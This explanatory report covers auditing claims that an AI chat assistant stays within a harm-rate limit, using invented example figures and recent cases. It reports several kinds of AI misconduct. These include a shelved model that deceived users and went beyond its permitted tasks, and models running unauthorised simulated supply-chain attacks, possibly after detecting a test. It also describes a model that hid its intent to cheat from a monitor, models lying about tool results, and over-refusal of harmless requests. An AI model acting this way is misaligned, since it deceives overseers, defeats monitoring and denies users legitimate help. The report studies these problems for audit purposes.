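Correcting the cause may take longer than containing the harm, so the operator should keep the emergency measures in place until the system has passed a retest. The retest must use new conversations. If engineers fixed the system by studying the 120 unsafe conversations that set off the alarm, its success on those 120 is weak evidence that it will handle other conversations safely. The operator should now have to show that the system complies, even if a regulator had to show the breach.

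Any retest must also take earlier failed attempts into account, because three attempts at a 5% error rate give an unacceptable system up to a 14% chance of passing. One solution is to permit an error rate of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each further attempt, which keeps the total below 5% however many attempts there are. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, passing on the first attempt would then require about 369,000 conversations without a harm event, and each further attempt would require about 69,000 more than the last.

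### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

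The press reports give no number for that threshold and no score for GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions a "safety threshold" but gives rates only for other models. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised simulated attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the 29.2% doesn't show where the threshold for GPT-6.1 was.

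The decision is good evidence that a large developer will hold back a finished model because of test results, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI based the decision on a threshold. Outsiders know roughly what OpenAI measured, but not the limit, the number of tests or the permitted error. They can't tell whether the model clearly failed or merely wasn't shown to be safe, or whether OpenAI set the limit before it saw the results.

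Jain described a trade-off behind the result. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that persistence may also lead a model to override limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which corresponds to the correction stage. If a later version passes, outsiders will not be able to tell from a statement like this one whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the threshold.

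## Auditing a claim that a system is within its threshold

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant publishes the claim "The rate of unsafe replies to users at risk of suicide is below the limit." The limit is 1 unsafe reply per 100,000 conversations, or 100 a month. The claim can be true even if the assistant does much more harm than readers would guess, so an auditor has to find out how the operator arrived at it. All figures for the assistant below are invented.

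### The events and the exposures

The auditor should first ask what the operator counted. In the earlier medicines example, replies that broke the written policy led to only 6 of the 30 monthly injuries. An operator that eliminated every breach could truthfully report zero violations while 24 users a month were still injured. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, O'Neil (2023) describes how her auditing firm begins by asking the people a system affects, "For whom could this fail?" Their answers suggest what to measure and may reveal a harm class that the operator never defined.

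The auditor should next check how the operator counts exposure. If 120 of 10 million monthly conversations contain an unsafe reply, the rate is 1.2 per 100,000, which is over the limit. Suppose the operator then has the assistant send users a daily greeting and counts each greeting as a conversation. This might add 5 million harmless conversations a month, which would lower the rate to 0.8 even though 120 conversations still contain an unsafe reply. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of events as well as the rate, and for the rule for when a conversation begins.

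### Traffic left out

Operators often have good reasons to leave some traffic out of a measurement. OpenAI's deployment simulations, for example, excluded conversations from business customers and from users who hadn't agreed to the use of their data. But the excluded conversations may be more dangerous than the rest.

Suppose the assistant has 9 million text conversations and 1 million voice conversations a month, and the operator measures only text. The text rate is 0.4 unsafe conversations per 100,000, or 36 a month. If the voice rate is 8 per 100,000, voice adds another 80. The total is 116, or 1.16 per 100,000, so the system is over its limit even though the published figure is correct for text.

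An auditor who can't measure the event rate in voice traffic can still calculate how high it would have to be for the system to exceed its limit. The limit allows 100 events and text accounts for 36, so the system exceeds it if voice causes more than 64. That is a rate of 6.4 per 100,000, or 16 times the text rate. If the operator had excluded half of all traffic, any rate above 1.6 per 100,000 in that half would put the system over the limit.

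Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a safety claim needs a defined set of operating conditions, as it does for self-driving cars. Without one, she thinks, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to evaluate properly. For the assistant, the conditions would include the languages, the age of users and the tools it can use. If a claim omits them, readers may assume that it covers all conditions.

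### The grader

If the grader catches only half of the unsafe conversations, an operator with 120 of them can truthfully say that its review confirmed 60. The auditor should ask for the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate, and for the date and source of the test cases used to measure them. Better still, the auditor can insert known unsafe conversations, as described earlier. The auditor should also choose the random sample, since an operator that chooses it can leave out the worst days.

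### Rules fixed in advance, and later changes

An operator might try four reasonable definitions of an unsafe reply, get 140, 115, 104 and 92 events a month, and publish only the lowest count. Each count is accurate under its own definition, but a reader of the published report couldn't tell that the other three existed. The auditor therefore needs a record of the definition and the threshold, dated before the measurement and held by someone other than the operator.

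If an operator later changes its definition of a harmful conversation, a rise can look like a fall. Last year, the operator counted 90 conversations in which the assistant encouraged self-harm or described a method, and 60 in which it merely failed to offer help, for a total of 150. This year there are 99 of the first kind and 80 of the second, but the operator has stopped counting the second. It reports a fall from 150 to 99, which is under the limit of 100. The count actually rose under both definitions, from 150 to 179 under the old one and from 90 to 99 under the new one. To prevent this, the operator should apply both definitions to the same sample in the year of the change and publish both results.

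The auditor must also check whether the model, the grader or the users have changed. Khlaaf notes that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failures of hardware parts. If a slang phrase always leads to an unsafe reply and appears in 1 of every 200,000 conversations, it adds 0.5 per 100,000 to the harm rate. If the phrase becomes ten times as common because of a popular song, its contribution rises to 5 per 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

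### Counts and intervals

The assistant's earlier rate of 0.4 per 100,000 came from 2 events in 500,000 conversations, which was too little data to show that it met the limit. The same rate from 20 events in 5 million conversations would have an upper bound of 0.58 per 100,000 and pass. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a report gives only the rate. With the raw counts, they can compute the interval, combine several months of results, or apply a different confidence level.

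### When the metric becomes a target

A measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target (*Goodhart's law*). A harm rate can become unreliable this way even when everyone is honest, because engineers naturally work to improve whatever the operator reports.

Training the model against the grader can make an operator underestimate harm. Suppose the assistant has 200 unsafe conversations a month, of which the grader catches 180. After training, the grader catches 10 and misses 50, because training changed only the wording of some harmful replies. The true number has fallen by 70%, but the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 17%. An operator that still assumes 90% will estimate 11 unsafe conversations when there are 60. The operator therefore has to measure sensitivity again after every round of training, or keep a separate grader that it never uses in training.

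Experiments have produced this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against one automatic grader while a second stood in for human judgement. The first grader's scores kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. Both graders scored the general quality of replies, not harm. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. When the pressure from this penalty was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention, so the monitor missed it.

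Harm can also move to a class that nobody counts. If the assistant's harm event is a reply that recommends a specific investment and misstates its fees, the assistant can stop naming investments and misstate the fees of "funds of this type" instead. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a related problem: simple detoxification methods lowered automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. An operator that counted only toxic replies would have recorded an improvement and missed this side effect.

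The easiest way to reduce bad replies is to refuse more often. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of them with its original safety instructions and 14% without. The G-CARB gate described earlier met its harm limit with one model by stopping 99% of tasks. Abbas and colleagues add that declining to answer puts little burden on the operator, because the unfinished work moves to the user. Sending cases to human reviewers also has a drawback, since reviewers have limited attention and tend to trust automated suggestions too much.

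Vehicle emissions testing provides a well-known case from another regulated industry. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

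Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the remedy is for an independent auditor to measure the system in ordinary use. An auditor can do this for a car with only the car and some instruments, but for a chat assistant they need access to other people's private conversations.

### What outsiders can test

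*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat in place of private logs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people shared in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. The two OpenAI researchers had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply for a random sample of about 100,000 of these conversations. A GPT-5 grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

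The lowest rate the test could register was one event in 100,000 replies (0.001%), and by the rule of three it could miss a rate up to about three times as high. Its predictions matched real use loosely, but better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. They were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. The test also detected "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

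Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents and tools, such as lying about what a tool returned, as for the other behaviours. A few very large errors probably account for much of that ratio, given how many predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat is of little use for such tasks anyway, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

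Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

This kind of test could show that a claim about the assistant was badly wrong, but it couldn't confirm a correct one. If an outsider replayed 100,000 conversations and found no unsafe replies, the upper bound on the rate would be 3 per 100,000, three times the limit, before any allowance for the mismatch with real traffic. If she found 30, the true rate would be 2.7 per 100,000 even if the test overestimated it elevenfold, and the operator would have to explain why it was above the limit. The factor of 11 comes from OpenAI's models and could be larger for another company's. She would also need access to the assistant with its usual filters, as the OpenAI researchers had.

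Replays may be more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. They caution that both methods may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, and that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. Their second grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

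Outsiders still can't see the live conversations, the traffic an operator excluded, or any measurements it made but didn't publish. They usually can't test the operator's grader or find out what happened to users afterwards. Even the evidence that WildChat works depends on rates that only OpenAI could compute.

### What the law asks auditors to measure

None of the recent American laws on AI audits requires an auditor to estimate a harm rate. The strictest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their yearly revenue exceeds 500 million dollars. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act.

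Under the Act, developers define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor therefore checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass. The unsafe replies in the example would not meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the same minimum size of disaster as California's SB 53.

The rules on independence and access are stronger. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials unredacted, but may restrict copying and note-taking. The public gets a redacted report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

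Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York don't require independent audits, but California has passed two laws about auditors. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which propose their own metrics and methods. Developers don't have to hire one. The final law omits the state commission and the assessments against an "advanced safety standard" that appear in the California Assembly's summary of an earlier version.

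From 2029, the other law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), their reports must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in evidence or access. This requirement could force an auditor to disclose that traffic was excluded, so it is the most useful provision here for checking a harm rate. But the law doesn't specify a quantity to measure. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both Californian laws and the Illinois one.

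Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to measure anything.

New York City's law on hiring tools is the exception because it prescribes a calculation, the impact ratio behind the four-fifths rule, but it has been hard to enforce. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in hiring decisions, and employers largely judge that for themselves.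 An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. An audit duty for harm rates would need to avoid this problem, for instance by requiring every operator above a certain size to file either a report or a signed statement of why it is exempt.

### Can a number settle a moral question?

People disagree about whether 50 unsafe conversations a month is acceptable in exchange for a useful assistant. Critics of formal metrics argue that a number can't settle this disagreement but may make it look settled. Selbst and colleagues, cited by Abbas and colleagues, called this the "formalism trap" in 2019. A board that sees "0.4, limit 0.5, passed" may stop asking whether the limit was right, and the discussion may shift to statistics that the people at risk can't follow.

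Abbas and colleagues accept the criticism and reply that "a score is not a license". A good score shows only that somebody has written down the assumptions about a harm, which others can then challenge. It doesn't show that the harm is acceptable. As with the misuse estimates, a critic who doubts an input, such as the guess that 1 unsafe conversation in 1,000 causes a death, can replace it and recalculate the limit.

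The reply works best for disagreements about inputs. Someone who believes that no company should offer this service to people in a suicidal crisis is not disputing an input, so a more accurate harm rate would not answer her objection. The reply also depends on publication, since outsiders cannot examine assumptions kept in an internal file. An operator can partly address both problems by publishing the objections next to the number.

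### A reporting template

Abbas and colleagues propose that operators report several things together, including how often the system declines to answer, how much work reaches human reviewers, and what each update changed. The template below adapts that idea to a harm threshold, the stricter limit of 50 unsafe conversations a month. All its entries are invented.

| Item | Entry for the assistant, September |
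|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.5 per 100,000 conversations contain an unsafe reply to a user at risk of suicide |
| Result | **Not shown.** The estimate is below the limit, but the upper bound is above it |
| Harm event | A reply that encourages self-harm, describes a method, or offers no help to a user who states an intention (version 3, fixed on 1 June) |
| Exposure | One conversation with at least one message from the user |
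| Traffic covered | 9.7 million of 10 million conversations |
| Traffic left out | 300,000 business conversations, whose contracts forbid review. A rate above about 2.3 per 100,000 there would put the estimated total over the limit |
| Reason for the limit | Matches the 1% error rate of crisis-line volunteers. Fixed and published on 1 June |
| Sample | 3 million random conversations, drawn by the auditor |
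| Raw counts | Model flagged 1,512; people read all of these and confirmed 12 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% (caught 180 of 200 unsafe conversations that the auditor inserted, which are not in the counts above) |
| Corrected rate | 0.44 per 100,000; one-sided 95% upper bound 0.72 |
| Changes since August | New model version on 28 August. Same definition and grader. August estimate: 0.47 |
| Other harm classes | Money losses: 30 per 100,000 (120 in the smaller language group). Disclosures: 2 per 100,000. Harmful refusals: 6 per 100,000, up from 4 |
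| Human review | On-call staff took over 900 conversations, after an average wait of 2 minutes |
| Known gaps | The bound ignores uncertainty about sensitivity. Inserted conversations may be easier to spot than real ones. Nobody followed up users. Misuse harm is not included |
| Auditor | Independent firm with access to the logs; the operator pays a fixed fee |
| Objections | Of 12 people consulted who had been at risk, 3 thought no limit above zero was acceptable |
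| Next step | Grade all of October's covered traffic, keep staff on call, and investigate the rise in refusals |
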